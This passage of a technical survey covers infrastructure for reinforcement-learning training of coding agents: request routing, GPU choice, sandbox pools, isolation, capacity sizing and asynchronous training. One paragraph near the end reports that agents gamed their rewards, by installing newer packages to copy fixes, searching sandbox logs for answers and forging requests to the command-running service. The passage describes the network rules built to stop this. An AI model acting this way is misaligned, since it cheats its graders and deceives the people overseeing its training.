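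*WAR* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) measured how much routing matters under load, using a 32-billion-parameter coding agent on 16 H100 GPUs with eight attempts per task. The baseline sent each new trajectory to the least busy server and kept its later turns there. With 4 tasks per step, servers found 94% of the context in the cache. With 64 tasks, the hit rate fell to about 10%, and keeping a trajectory on the same server was of little use, because servers evicted its cache during long tool calls to make room for other agents.

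WAR holds requests in a central queue and scores them. With the signs written out, a request's score is

$$S=w_1\,t\,\mathbf 1[t>c\,t_{\max}]-w_2\,\hat T+w_3\,H-w_4\,N$$

$t$ is how long the request has waited, $t_{\max}$ is the idle time after which its sandbox shuts down, and $c$ is a safety fraction below 1. $\hat T$ is the expected number of turns, estimated from finished attempts at the same task. $H$ is the cache hit rate on the candidate server, and $N$ is the number of requests already running there. The weights make the first term by far the largest, so a request whose sandbox is about to expire goes first. After that, the scheduler prioritizes short trajectories, then cached context, then idle servers. A separate rule limits how many requests each server handles at once.

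At 64 tasks per step, this kept the hit rate at about 50% and raised throughput by 47% for both prefill and decode. At 4 tasks per step, it gave no speedup and slowed decode by 4%. Xu and colleagues compared only runs whose token counts were within 5% of the baseline's, so the gain doesn't come from shorter trajectories.

In another test, removing the waiting term at 64 tasks per step cut rollout time by 46.9%. It also cut the number of tokens produced by 41.3%, because sandboxes expired in the queue and ended trajectories early. Most of the apparent speedup therefore came from losing data. With the waiting term in place, the scheduler changes the order in which trajectories run without changing which ones are available for training.

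### Matching GPUs to prefill and decode

The two phases of generation favour different chips because they use the model's weights differently. Each weight takes two bytes in 16-bit form, and the model performs roughly two arithmetic operations with it per token. If one pass over the weights handles $n$ tokens, the GPU therefore performs about $n$ operations for every byte it reads. An H800 can perform 989.5 trillion operations and read 3.35 trillion bytes per second, or 295 operations per byte. An H20 can perform 148 trillion operations and read 4 trillion bytes per second, or 37 operations per byte.

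A pass that decodes one token for each of 32 trajectories is below both thresholds, so memory bandwidth limits its speed. A prefill pass over 2,000 new tokens is far above both, so arithmetic capacity limits its speed. The estimate leaves out reads of the KV cache, which make decode even more dependent on memory bandwidth. For about the same price, two H800s have 2.2 times the arithmetic capacity of six H20s, while the H20s have 3.6 times the bandwidth. This explains the results for FrozenLake, where frequent observations favoured the H800s, and for mathematics, where long reasoning favoured the H20s.

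RollArt lets the user assign each type of task to a type of GPU. Gao and colleagues compared three sets of rollout GPUs that cost nearly the same. A mixture of 64 H800s and 24 H20s completed steps 1.12 to 1.37 times as fast as 72 H800s, and 1.30 to 1.68 times as fast as 208 H20s. Fixing the assignment in advance worked in their week-long production run because the number of turns in each type of task stayed fairly stable, but it would work less well if the policy learned to solve a task in a quite different way.

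A finer division puts the prefill and decode of the same request on different GPUs. This stops new observations from interrupting other agents' decoding, but the system has to transfer the KV cache between GPUs. In RollArt, the split made rollouts for coding tasks only 3% to 5% faster with a dense model, which uses all its weights for every token, and 11% to 21% faster with a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of them.

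Whether to split at all depends on the load. On 16 GPUs, *PEARL* found that the best split beat shared GPUs by 9.7% with a batch of 32 trajectories and by 1.4% with 80. With 96, shared GPUs were 6.1% faster. The system built for that paper therefore predicts the duration of each arrangement and chooses the shortest. For shared GPUs, its estimate is

$$T=S\left[\frac{B\,\Delta L}{N}\,t_{\text{pre}}+r\left(A+b\,\frac{B}{N}\right)+T_{\text{over}}\right]+T_{\text{env}}$$

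where $B$ trajectories run on $N$ workers and the slowest trajectory has $S$ turns. Each turn adds $\Delta L$ tokens to read, at $t_{\text{pre}}$ seconds each, and $r$ tokens to write. $A$ is the fixed time per decoding step, mainly for reading the weights, and $b$ is the extra time for each trajectory on a worker. The last two terms are overhead and time in the environment. Adding workers shrinks the terms with $N$ in them but not $rA$, hence the diminishing returns from extra GPUs. For a split arrangement, the system estimates the prefill and decode paths separately and takes the longer. It also allows for decode GPUs that sit partly idle while tools run, because they have no prefill work to fill the gaps.

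PEARL repeats the calculation whenever GPUs join or leave. Some of these GPUs are in cheap cloud machines that the provider can reclaim, and others are training GPUs that would be idle until the next batch is ready. Lending a training GPU to the rollout took about 6 seconds and returning it took 3 to 4 seconds, so PEARL lends one only if the expected time saving is greater.

With the same supply of outside GPUs, PEARL achieved 6% to 27% more throughput than a system without these features for an 8-billion-parameter model, and 7% to 36% more for a 30-billion-parameter one. Its throughput was also 2.17 to 2.79 times that of a fixed system with 4 rollout GPUs, but PEARL had up to 16. When the rollout had only 4 GPUs, a forced split reduced throughput by 21% and 31% for the two models. Lending idle training GPUs more than made up for this loss, raising throughput to about twice the baseline.

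### Scoring without reserved GPUs

The GPUs that Gao and colleagues reserved for scoring had an average utilisation of only 7.4%. The scoring model's weights never change during training, and each score depends only on the trajectory it receives, so scoring can run anywhere. RollArt runs it on a serverless platform, which supplies processors on demand and shares them among many users.

The test used three mathematics jobs on 16 H800s, eight of which did the training. When the other eight were split evenly between generating text and scoring it, a rollout took 158 seconds. When all eight generated text and the serverless platform did the scoring, it took 77 seconds. Sending a trajectory away for scoring added 0.01 seconds on average and 2.1 seconds at most. Much of the gain presumably came from doubling the GPUs available for generation. The comparison holds the local cluster at 16 GPUs but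 doesn't count the processors on the serverless platform, so the saving in money may not match the saving in time.

A team without such a platform can share GPUs instead. *RollPacker* (Gao, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), an earlier system from the same group, runs the scoring model on the same GPUs as the policy. It keeps most of the scoring model's layers in main memory and copies them to the GPU as needed.

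RollPacker also shortens the scoring of code. In one experiment, about 5% of prompts hit the 30-second limit on running a program and delayed the rest. For each test, the system now sets the limit at 1.5 times the run time of the slowest correct solution so far, but always between 2 and 30 seconds. Together, the changes to scoring sped up training with a 7-billion-parameter model by a further factor of 1.55. The new limit can also change what the policy learns, because a correct program that exceeds it gets a reward of zero.

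### Shortening the wait for the last trajectories

A synchronous step must still wait for its longest trajectory. One way to shorten the wait is to start long trajectories early. Suppose two servers must run four one-minute jobs and one four-minute job. If the short jobs go first, the long one starts after two minutes and the rollout takes six. Starting the long job first cuts the total to four minutes, because the other server runs all the short jobs in the meantime.

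The scheduler has to predict which trajectories will be long. *Seer* (2025), a system for synchronous training, estimates length from other attempts at the same prompt and runs trajectories in approximately longest-first order. *Heddle* (2026) argues that this kind of estimate is too crude for agents, because attempts at one prompt can develop very differently. It updates its prediction after every turn, while the tool is running, so that the calculation adds no delay. WAR instead runs short trajectories first to free their cache memory for the long ones. Its experiments don't include a longest-first version, so they don't show which order is better for agents when memory is tight. Both orders keep every trajectory in the batch.

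Speculative decoding speeds up the long trajectories themselves. A fast method drafts the next several tokens, and the model checks them all in one pass. The model keeps the drafted tokens before the first one it rejects, replaces that token with one of its own, and continues from there. With the right acceptance rule, the output has exactly the same distribution as with ordinary decoding, so the training data doesn't change.

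WAR drafts tokens by looking for the latest few tokens in earlier trajectories and copying what followed. This needs no second model, which would have to be updated as the policy's weights change. It works well for coding agents because they often write similar code, especially in several attempts at the same task. In the first training step, with 16 tasks per step, each check of a draft added an average of 2.6 tokens to the text with four attempts per task and 5.5 with eight.

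Checking a draft means processing more tokens in each pass over the weights. This adds little time when few trajectories are running and the GPU has spare arithmetic capacity, but on a busy GPU the extra work can outweigh the benefit. In a test with fixed input and output lengths, speculative decoding was slower than ordinary decoding at batch sizes above 16. Xu and colleagues therefore switch it on only when a server has few active requests, as happens near the end of a rollout.

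Another approach is to launch more attempts than the step needs and stop when enough have finished. In the exponential model from the previous section, a step with 128 trajectories takes $5.43m$, where $m$ is the average duration. If the system launches 160 and stops after the first 128, the expected time is

$$m\left(\frac{1}{160}+\frac{1}{159}+\dots+\frac{1}{33}\right)\approx1.60\,m$$

Running 25% more attempts makes the rollout 3.4 times as fast, provided the extra attempts don't slow the others down. But the batch now contains almost no attempts longer than $1.60m$, although one in five would naturally run longer. If the policy needs long attempts to solve hard tasks, it will seldom learn from its successes on those tasks.

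RollPacker limits this bias by postponing slow prompts. In a normal round, it needs 128 prompts with eight attempts each, but it launches 160 prompts with ten attempts each. It keeps the first eight attempts to finish for each prompt and the first 128 prompts to complete eight attempts. The remaining prompts go into a queue. When the queue holds 128 prompts, RollPacker runs them in a long round without extra attempts or early stopping. In one test, every fifth round was a long one.

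The prompts change only in order, as Gao and colleagues say, but the short rounds still discard the two slowest attempts at each one. If four of ten attempts succeed and the two slowest are among those four, the remaining group has a success rate of 25% instead of 40%, and the policy learns nothing from the long solutions. RollPacker's validation scores were nearly identical to those of ordinary synchronous training, so the bias did little harm on its single-turn tasks.

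Zhou, Li and colleagues' *APRIL* (2025) launches twice as many attempts as it needs, stops once the target number have finished, and saves the unfinished ones. In the next step it resumes these partial rollouts before starting new ones, so long attempts reach the trainer late instead of being discarded. The drawback is that different versions of the policy generate different parts of the same trajectory. About 40% of the tokens in a typical later step came from an earlier one, and no attempt spanned more than five versions. Most learning curves were nearly the same as without partial rollouts, and some runs ended with scores 7–8% higher.

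These gains come from different models, tasks and baselines:

| Method | Workload | Measured gain | Effect on the training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speculative decoding, Xu and colleagues | Coding agent | 48% more decode throughput with 4 tasks per step; 5% with 64 | None in principle |
| Extra attempts, RollArt | Mathematics with tools | Rollout 1.30 times as fast with 12.5% more attempts; 1.62 times with 69% more | Drops slow attempts |
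| Postponing slow prompts, RollPacker | Single-turn mathematics, code and questions | Training 1.30 to 2.21 times as fast | Delays slow prompts and drops some slow attempts at the others |
| Partial rollouts, Zhou and colleagues | Single-turn mathematics | Throughput 24–44% higher with GRPO, 8–11% with DAPO | Delays long attempts and mixes policy versions |

Carrying an agent's unfinished trajectory through a weight update is harder than carrying over a partial mathematics answer, which only requires saving the text. The system must also preserve the files the agent has edited and its running processes, either by keeping its sandbox running during the update or by saving the sandbox's state and restoring it later.

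## Pools of environments

The environment pool must keep an agent's files and processes intact through a weight update. *DeepSeek Elastic Compute (DSec)* (Huang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes the pool that the Chinese company DeepSeek uses for training and evaluation. One unit of about 160 machines serves about 3 million sandboxes a day, with up to 380,000 running at once. *Sandman* describes Amazon's pool, which created 3.1 million sandboxes in two weeks for 122 training runs.

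Most of these sandboxes spend most of their time waiting for the model's next action. In sampled Amazon runs, they waited for 74–91% of the time. Processors are therefore seldom the limit, and pools are more likely to run short of memory, network addresses, disk bandwidth or capacity in the shared services that handle every request.

### Requests, admission and placement

Training runs request sandboxes in bursts. In one Amazon campaign, sandbox creation averaged 1.8 per second but reached 132 per second when two runs started together. A single DeepSeek job can request 32,000 sandboxes. Each request must be admitted, assigned a machine and given a network address, and any of these steps can fail even when thousands of processors are free. In another Amazon campaign, 99.5% of failures to obtain a sandbox occurred because the cluster's admission checks had become unreachable.

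The simplest remedy is to slow the requests down. Sandman uses a token bucket, a counter that refills at a fixed rate up to a maximum. Each creation uses one token, and requests wait when the bucket is empty. If an overloaded cluster still refuses a request, Sandman tries again after a randomised delay, up to 30 times. The limit applies to each client separately, so several jobs can together overload the cluster even if each stays within its limit.

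*Sandman* tests this with 10,000 simultaneous requests from 16 client processes, counting a sandbox as delivered once it has run its first command. Sandman delivered half of the sandboxes in 116 seconds and all of them in 308. A tuned version of agent-sandbox, an open-source alternative, took 198 seconds for half and 547 for all. Each system ran only once. The settings also let Sandman create up to 320 sandboxes per second but limited agent-sandbox to 53, so agent-sandbox needed at least 189 seconds to finish. In repeated runs with the network protections off, the times for full delivery overlapped (237–282 seconds for Sandman and 259–301 for agent-sandbox), but Sandman still delivered the first half more than twice as fast.

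Pacing made a bigger difference than the choice of system. With its default client, agent-sandbox delivered 1,124 of the 10,000 sandboxes. Retries raised this to 6,459, and retries with pacing raised it to 10,000.

Once the pool admits a request, it has to choose a machine for the sandbox. Putting many new sandboxes on a few machines can exhaust those machines' ready supply of network addresses. Amazon's engineers created two batches of 1,000 sandboxes on 375 machines. Under the default scheduler, one machine received 65 sandboxes, and 254 sandboxes failed to get an address at the first attempt. Under a rule that spread them out, no machine received more than 3, and every sandbox got an address at the first attempt. The 99th-percentile start-up time fell from 57 seconds to 8. This was a single pair of batches, so other activity on the cluster may account for part of the difference. The drawback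 of spreading is that a sandbox may land on a machine that doesn't have its image.

DSec's scheduler picks a few machines at random and chooses the least loaded of them. The chosen machine then checks its own capacity and can reject the sandbox, in which case the scheduler tries another. Without the random sampling, several schedulers using load figures a few seconds old would all send their sandboxes to the same machine, the one listed as least loaded in the whole cluster.

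Reflection, the company that trained Beam, needed sandboxes faster than one Kubernetes control plane could create them. (Kubernetes is the standard open-source software for running containers across many machines.) According to the *Beam Model Technical Report*, the company combined more than 20 clusters from two cloud providers in four regions. A gateway ranks the clusters in a fixed order for each task and tries the next one when a cluster is too full. Because the order is fixed, repeated attempts at a task tend to go to a cluster that may already have its image.

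DeepSeek instead rents extra machines for the peaks. When its own cluster passes 80% utilisation, DSec sends some new sandboxes to the cloud. It sends only those whose images are among the 30 terabytes copied there, which are enough for 70% of container tasks.

### Fetching the image

A sandbox starts from an image that contains its operating system, packages and code. Creating a sandbox on Amazon's machines took a median of 17.4 seconds when the image had to be downloaded and 4.1 seconds when it was already on the machine. When many sandboxes start at once, the downloads also compete with one another, which is why start-up accounted for most of the time in the failing steps that Gao and colleagues measured.

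Keeping every image on every machine isn't practical. Huang and colleagues found that the images and related files in use during one week totaled more than 130 terabytes. Within one job, the median container image was used by only three sandboxes, so a machine that had just downloaded an image would seldom need it again.

But sandboxes read only between 4.2% and 13.3% of the data in their images, in samples across five programming languages. *Lazy loading* therefore fetches a file's contents from shared storage only when a program first reads it. The machine keeps a local index of the files and starts the sandbox at once. Huang and colleagues compared the methods with 8,192 containers on ten machines. With lazy loading, all tasks finished in about 35 minutes, as fast as when every image was already on the local disks. With full downloads, they took over an hour. Lazy loading also cut disk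 writes per machine from 1,600 gigabytes to about 700.

Part of the download time moves into the agent's first commands, which wait for the files they open. The method also needs fast shared storage and extra software on every machine. Amazon's team decided against it because of the extra software. Reflection adopted it and also keeps common base images on its machines in advance.

Layers reduce the work of maintaining so many images. For the date-parser task, one layer might hold Linux and Python, another the repository with its dependencies, and a third the agent's tools. DSec stacks these read-only layers when the sandbox starts and puts a writable layer on top for the agent's changes. In one week, its container service used 11,266 base images and 102,171 repository layers. To update a tool, DeepSeek rebuilds one layer. If each combination were a single image, it would have to rebuild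 every image that contained the tool. Sandboxes also start faster with layers than with archives that each sandbox must unpack. In a test that replayed recorded tool calls, layers cut the total time from 79 minutes to 45.

A cache between the machines and the image registry can be enough for a smaller set of images. After Gao and colleagues added an internal copy of the registry and a shared cache to their production system, more than 99.99% of starts succeeded, and at most ten out of hundreds of thousands were unusually slow.

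### Containers, gVisor and microVMs

The pool's designers also have to decide how strongly to separate the agent from the machine. A *container* isolates a group of processes but shares the machine's kernel, the core of the operating system. *gVisor* handles most of a program's requests to the operating system in a separate kernel that runs as an ordinary program. A *microVM* is a stripped-down virtual machine with its own Linux kernel.

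| | Start-up | Compatibility | Isolation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Container | Median of 1.5 to 2.5 seconds in Amazon's tests, one at a time | Runs most Linux software | Shares the machine's kernel |
| gVisor | Not included in Amazon's tests | Some Linux features are missing or behave differently | Its own kernel stands between the agent and the machine's |
| MicroVM | Slower than a container from scratch; 0.08 seconds from a snapshot | Close to an ordinary Linux machine | Has its own kernel |
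| Full virtual machine | Slow, with the most overhead | Runs Android and other complete systems | Has its own kernel and operating system |

(The microVM in the 0.08-second test was smaller than the containers, so the two times aren't directly comparable.)

Reflection first used only gVisor. As its tasks became more complicated, especially those that run several containers together, more and more of them ran into gVisor's missing features and subtle bugs. The affected tasks included some important external benchmarks. In training, such a bug can make a correct patch fail its tests. The company moved these tasks to microVMs and kept gVisor for the rest.

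DeepSeek uses containers for most software tasks and microVMs for security tasks. A machine has held 3,200 containers or 800 microVMs in production, so stronger isolation can reduce capacity considerably. The containers run inside larger virtual machines, which limits the damage if an agent breaks out or crashes the kernel. One agent crashed the kernel by running a recursive text search from the root directory.

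Amazon uses ordinary containers, and *Sandman* does not claim that they would stop a malicious neighbour. Isolation also depends on the network. In a check of an earlier version, an unrelated program on the cluster was able to run commands inside the sandboxes and could have changed a grading result. Sandman now requires a password-like token for each sandbox and filters traffic in both directions. The filters increased the median sandbox creation time from 2.2 to 3.7 seconds.

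### Commands, idle time and pauses

Once a sandbox is running, a well-designed pool adds little delay per command. Over 30,720 commands that did nothing, the median delay was 2.0 milliseconds for Sandman, 14.3 for agent-sandbox and 203.5 for OpenSandbox, another open-source system. These delays add up to about 0.08, 0.6 and 8 seconds over forty turns. The difference between the first two hardly matters when an attempt takes 15 minutes. How the agent connects to the sandbox can matter more. An earlier version of Sandman created a network service for each sandbox, which delayed the first command on a ready sandbox by more than two seconds.

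Since sandboxes are mostly idle, a pool can allocate more resources than it has. About 90% of DeepSeek's sandboxes use at most 5% of the processor time they request. Amazon reserves everything each sandbox requests, so one type of machine has enough memory for only 21 sandboxes, though it has enough processor capacity for 46.

Such *overcommitment* can slow an agent down when other programs on the same machine become busy. Huang and colleagues tested a chess program alongside other work that took up half the machine. Its moves took 45.2% longer than when it ran alone, or 17.3% longer when the scheduler gave it priority and kept the other work off the processor cores it was using. A crowded machine can therefore lower the score of an agent that has a fixed time for each move.

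A pool can also pause sandboxes that won't be needed for a while. DeepSeek's cluster often interrupts a training job to give its GPUs to another, which leaves thousands of sandboxes idle. For a container, DSec freezes the processes and moves their memory to disk. For a microVM, it saves the memory and processor state in a snapshot and shuts the machine down. The next command automatically resumes either kind.

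That preserves the sandbox, but the program that runs the agent's loop also has state. DeepSeek used to run this program inside the GPU job, so an interruption destroyed it. To recover, the system replayed a log of the agent's commands and returned the recorded results instead of running the commands again, which could have changed the files twice. Since DeepSeek-V4.1, the program has run in the pool next to the sandbox, and a restarted job reconnects to it. *InfiX-V1* (2026), the technical report on a 209-billion-parameter model, describes a similar pause for weight updates. Its system suspends unfinished attempts between actions, stops the task's clock and resumes the attempts after the update.

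### Snapshots as new environments

A disk snapshot saves files, while a memory snapshot also saves running programs. DSec can take a disk snapshot of a sandbox at any point and start new sandboxes from it. The snapshot is small because it saves only the changes since the base image.

DeepSeek uses snapshots to have agents build training environments. An agent opens a sandbox, installs a project's dependencies and gets its tests to run. DSec then saves a snapshot of the sandbox, and later agents start from it. A separate system checks the quality of each environment before training uses it. Without snapshots, someone would have to turn the session into a build recipe, which might not produce the same files.

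The same mechanism allows *forking*, in which several attempts start from one saved state. For eight attempts at the date-parser task, the pool could install the packages once and start all eight from the snapshot. But every copy contains whatever the first session left behind. If the agent that built the environment tested a reference solution, later agents could find the answer in its traces. DeepSeek therefore uses separate accounts for building and training and removes leftover data before saving the snapshot.

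A system that restores sandboxes quickly can still fail to deliver some of them under load. In Amazon's burst tests, CubeSandbox, the microVM system behind the 0.08-second figure, delivered at most 8,943 sandboxes out of 9,843 requests. It ran inside virtual machines with one of its health checks disabled, so a better installation might deliver more.

### Warm pools, reuse and deletion

A *warm pool* starts sandboxes before they are needed. Amazon tested one in three pairs of training runs, using it for grading, where each patch needs a clean sandbox. The median wait for a grading sandbox fell from 6.2 to 0.12 seconds. However, the runs with the pool reserved 2.46 times as many processor-hours for sandboxes, mostly for idle ones, because a warm sandbox can serve only tasks that use its image.

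It was unclear whether the warm pool sped up training. Steps after the first were 8.7 seconds shorter on average with the pool, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 38.4 seconds shorter to 21.0 seconds longer. In earlier Amazon campaigns, sandboxes cost 1.7–4.0% as much as the GPUs. If that held here, the extra sandbox hours would add 2.5–5.8% of the GPU bill, and the pool would have to speed up training by roughly that much to pay for itself. Amazon now creates sandboxes on demand by default. Replays of recorded runs suggest that deleting idle sandboxes after 5 minutes instead of 35 would halve the idle time and still meet about 95% of requests immediately.

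Reusing a sandbox avoids starting a new one, but changes from the previous use can carry over. Resetting the repository with Git doesn't undo changes to installed packages, background processes or files outside the repository. Sandman records the state of these at the start, restores it after each use, and deletes the sandbox if it can't restore it. On SWE-bench Verified, 8 of 64,199 checks required a fresh sandbox. On SWE-Gym, another collection of repair tasks, 23.7% of checks required one, often because the tests had rebuilt part of the project.

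A pool can easily lose track of sandboxes and fail to delete them. Suppose a trainer requests a sandbox, times out after a minute and retries. If the cluster had already accepted the first request, it may still finish creating that sandbox, and nothing will delete it. In one Amazon stress test, there were at least 4,181 more live sandboxes than agents.

Sandman therefore tracks each request until it finishes, even after the caller has cancelled it. It either adds a late sandbox to the warm pool or deletes it, retrying the deletion until the cluster confirms it. In a test with 300 creations and random cancellations, Sandman left no sandboxes behind. OpenSandbox left one running for 191 of 215 cancelled requests.

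Pools also delete a sandbox after a period without activity, as a backstop. If this time limit is too short, it can end attempts that are still waiting for the model, as happened in Xu and colleagues' routing test.

### How many sandboxes a step needs

Little's law relates the number of sandboxes in use to how often new ones start and how long each one lasts:

$$L=\lambda W$$

$L$ is the average number of live sandboxes, $\lambda$ is the number started per minute, and $W$ is the average time each is held. The law holds no matter how the individual times vary, as long as the system is in a steady state.

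Suppose a run needs 2,048 trajectories in each 20-minute step, and each holds a sandbox for 15 minutes on average. Then

$$\lambda=\frac{2048}{20}=102.4\text{ per minute},\qquad L=102.4\times15=1536.$$

If new trajectories start continually, the run needs about 1,536 sandboxes on average and creates 1.7 per second. It needs some spare capacity because the number in use fluctuates. If trajectories started independently at random, the standard deviation would be about $\sqrt{1536}\approx39$, so 1,650 sandboxes would nearly always be enough. Starting trajectories together in groups of eight causes larger fluctuations.

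A synchronous step starts every trajectory together, so it needs 2,048 sandboxes at the start. The number in use falls as trajectories finish and averages 1,536 over the step, but the pool has to be large enough for the peak. With only 1,536 sandboxes, 512 trajectories would wait for others to finish. At 21 sandboxes per machine, as on Amazon's cluster, the synchronous run needs 98 machines, while a run that uses a steady 1,536 sandboxes needs 74, before any spare capacity. At a creation rate of 20 sandboxes per second, the last agents also start about 102 seconds after the first.

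$W$ must cover the whole time a sandbox is reserved. If grading takes two minutes in a second sandbox while the first stays open, as in Amazon's current trainer, the steady run needs $102.4\times17\approx1{,}741$ sandboxes for the agents and $102.4\times2\approx205$ for grading, or 1,946 in total. The average must also include the rare long attempts. DeepSeek's containers have a median lifetime of 17.4 minutes, but 1% last more than three hours, so using the median could seriously underestimate the number of sandboxes needed.

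Leaked sandboxes add up in the same way. If one request in a hundred leaves behind a sandbox that runs for four hours, the pool will eventually hold $1.024\times240\approx246$ abandoned sandboxes, adding 16% to the number the run needs.

The formula also gives the throughput of a pool of fixed size. If the pool has 1,536 sandboxes and slow downloads lengthen each sandbox's lifetime from 15 to 16 minutes, throughput falls to 1,536/16 = 96 trajectories per minute. The trainer gets 1,920 trajectories in 20 minutes instead of 2,048, even if none of its GPUs waits directly for a download.

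### When a fault becomes a reward

A fault in the pool wastes time, and it also distorts the update if the trainer records it as a failure by the agent. In the earlier group of eight attempts at the date-parser task, two succeed, and each success should have an advantage of +1.73. If the grading sandbox for one of them times out and the trainer records a reward of 0, the mean falls to 1/8 and the correct attempt gets an advantage of −0.38. The update then makes every action in a working solution less likely.

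The damage is greater on easy tasks. If all eight attempts succeed, the group should produce no gradient. But if one of those correct attempts times out and is scored zero, it gets an advantage of −2.65 and the other seven get +0.38. Even if only 1% of attempts fail this way, independently of one another, about 8% of groups of eight contain at least one false zero.

Dropping every group in which an attempt hit a fault avoids false rewards but changes the mix of tasks. Suppose half the tasks use small repositories, where 1% of attempts hit a fault, and half use large ones, where 10% do. With eight attempts per group, 92% of the small-repository groups avoid faults, but only 43% of the large-repository groups do. Dropping the rest cuts the large repositories' share of the training data from 50% to 32%. If those tasks are also harder, the policy trains less on the tasks where it most needs training.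 Launching spare environments and keeping the first to finish has a similar effect.

The trainer described in *Sandman* distinguishes infrastructure faults from failed tests. After a fault, it repeats the grading, and if it still gets no verdict, it samples another attempt at the task. An attempt scores zero only if a test fails or the patch doesn't apply. Replacing an attempt keeps the task in the batch unless its environment fails every time.

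The system can safely retry creating a sandbox if the pool cleans up the first one. But an agent's command may have partly run before it timed out, which makes repeating it unsafe, so Sandman sends each command only once.

Time limits can introduce bias as well. Amazon checked 280 tasks with a limit of 120 seconds for a sandbox to become ready, including the image download, and nine tasks got no verdict. Such a limit can exclude a task because its image is large, regardless of the task's difficulty. Sandman now allows a separate limit for each job. The pause in *InfiX-V1* keeps a weight update from using up an agent's time.

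Some environments give wrong rewards even when nothing breaks. Amazon's engineers ran the reference solutions for the 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks under different conditions. The verdict changed for 15 of them, 11 of those when the sandbox had no internet access. Before training, the engineers now use the training run's settings to check that each task's reference solution passes and an empty patch fails. The check takes 0.06 to 0.14 sandbox-hours per task. It too changes the training set, because the team removes the tasks that fail it.

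Network access can also cause the opposite error, in which an agent is rewarded for a solution it didn't find itself. In the date-parser task, an agent could download the next release and copy the fix. Some agents at DeepSeek installed newer releases of packages to look for existing implementations of the function they had to write. Others searched the sandbox's logs for answers or sent forged requests to the program that runs their commands. Cutting off the internet altogether would make some correct solutions fail, so Huang and colleagues set network rules for each task. They also block access to the logs and internal connections. Reflection can direct package requests to a chosen snapshot of the registry, which could provide the dependencies without the later fix.

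The hardest faults to classify are those that the agent causes. At DeepSeek, one agent ran a command that prints the same line forever and filled tens of gigabytes of storage. If the trainer treats this as an infrastructure fault and retries the rollout, the policy never learns to avoid the command. If it gives zero reward for every crash, it also penalizes agents for crashes caused by a kernel bug or by another agent on the same machine. To tell these cases apart, the pool has to record what each sandbox was doing when it failed.

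## Running generation and training at the same time

No matter how good the scheduler and environment pool are, a synchronous run can't start training until the last trajectory in the batch has finished. In asynchronous training, the trainer uses finished trajectories while the generation servers continue with others. This removes most of the waiting, but the weights change while trajectories are being generated, so the trainer usually works with data from slightly older weights.

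### Four designs on one timeline

Suppose three slots generate trajectories for a separate trainer, and each batch has three trajectories. Two of every three trajectories take 2 minutes and the third takes 6. Training on a batch takes 2 minutes. Each character in this timeline stands for one minute. A digit is the version of the weights generating the text, t is training, and a dot is idle time.

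```
Synchronous
slot 1   00......11......
slot 2   00......11......
slot 3   000000..111111..
trainer  ......tt......tt

One step behind
slot 1   00....00....11..
slot 2   00....00....11..
slot 3   0000000000001111
trainer  ......tt....tt..

Asynchronous, staleness limit of 2
slot 1   0000000000223333
slot 2   0000001122222222
slot 3   0000001111113333
trainer  ....tttt..tt..tt

Weight updates in the middle of a trajectory
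slot 1   0000001122223333
slot 2   0000001122223333
slot 3   0000001122223333
trainer  ....tttt..tt..tt
```

The synchronous run completes a step every 8 minutes. In the run that is one step behind, the servers generate the next batch while the trainer works on the previous one, which cuts the time per step to 6 minutes. Slots 1 and 2 still spend two thirds of their time waiting for slot 3.

In the asynchronous run, each slot starts a new trajectory as soon as it is free, and the trainer takes any three finished trajectories as a batch. A batch contains 2 + 2 + 6 = 10 minutes of generation, so three busy slots produce a batch every 3⅓ minutes on average. A slot uses the same weights for a whole trajectory. For example, slot 1 starts a long trajectory after minute 4 with version 0 of the weights. When that trajectory reaches the trainer, after minute 10, the current version is 2.

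In the last design, the servers load new weights as soon as they are ready, and unfinished trajectories continue with them. The speed is the same in this example, but the tokens are newer, and the same long trajectory now mixes three versions. (The example leaves out the time needed to load weights and process old text again.)

Hugging Face's *Keep the Tokens Flowing* (2026) compares 16 open-source training libraries. As of March 2026, nine of them could keep a limited queue of several batches between generation and training, and four could run exactly one step behind.

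### One pass through the loop

In simplified form, RollArt's training loop is:

```
repeat:
    batch = buffer.wait_for_batch(max_staleness)
    servers.pause()
    servers.load(trainer.latest_weights)
    servers.resume()        # rebuild KV caches, continue trajectories
    trainer.train(batch)    # servers keep generating meanwhile
```

Scored trajectories collect in a buffer until there are enough for a batch. The servers then pause, load the weights from the previous training step and resume. Training on the new batch starts after they resume, so it overlaps with the next stretch of generation.

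The staleness limit $\alpha$ applies when the trainer assembles the batch. If the current version is $n$, every trajectory must have started with version $n-\alpha$ or later. RollArt aborts trajectories that are too old, which in effect sets a time limit. With $\alpha=1$ and steps of 20 minutes, a trajectory has at most about 40 minutes to reach the trainer. *Part II* (Lu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes ROLL Flash, which instead limits how many trajectories start. Its buffer never holds more than $1+\alpha$ batches and no trajectories are wasted, but training has to wait for any trajectory that would otherwise become too old.

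Libraries also differ in how they pause generation to update the weights. According to Hugging Face, PipelineRL swaps the weights between decoding steps, which interrupts generation for 1 to 10 milliseconds. SkyRL aborts the running requests and resubmits them with the text generated so far. By default, open-instruct holds back new work and waits for the active tasks to finish, so its servers gradually empty before each update.

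If a trajectory continues with new weights, RollArt has to rebuild the trajectory's KV cache. In the earlier example of a 40-turn rollout with a 4,000-token prompt and 1,000-token observations, prefill with a cache came to 43,000 tokens. One update at turn 20 adds about 23,000 tokens. Updates at turns 10, 20 and 30 add about 69,000, which brings total prefill to 2.6 times the original amount. A server can keep using the old cache instead, but the new tokens then depend on keys and values that the new weights would not have produced.

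### Where the gain comes from

Asynchrony doesn't reduce the amount of work. Suppose a batch needs $G$ GPU-hours of generation and $U$ GPU-hours of training, and the cluster has $K$ GPUs. If a synchronous run kept every GPU busy, first generating and then training, a step would take $(G+U)/K$ hours. An asynchronous run divides the GPUs into $K_g$ for generation and $K_u$ for training, and the slower group sets the pace:

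$$T_{\text{async}}=\max\left(\frac{G}{K_g},\ \frac{U}{K_u}\right)\ \ge\ \frac{G+U}{K}$$

The inequality holds because the larger of two numbers can't be below their weighted average, here with weights $K_g/K$ and $K_u/K$. The two sides are equal when the operator splits the GPUs in proportion to the work, so that $K_g/K_u=G/U$. An asynchronous run can therefore at best match a perfectly efficient synchronous run.

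It wins in practice because synchronous runs are far from perfectly efficient. If stragglers keep the GPUs busy for only a fraction $u$ of the rollout, the synchronous step takes $(G/u+U)/K$, and the largest possible speedup is

$$\frac{G/u+U}{G+U}$$

Take 64 GPUs, 48 GPU-hours of generation, 16 of training, and a rollout that uses half its capacity. The synchronous step takes 90 minutes to generate and 15 to train, or 105 in total. The asynchronous step depends on the split:

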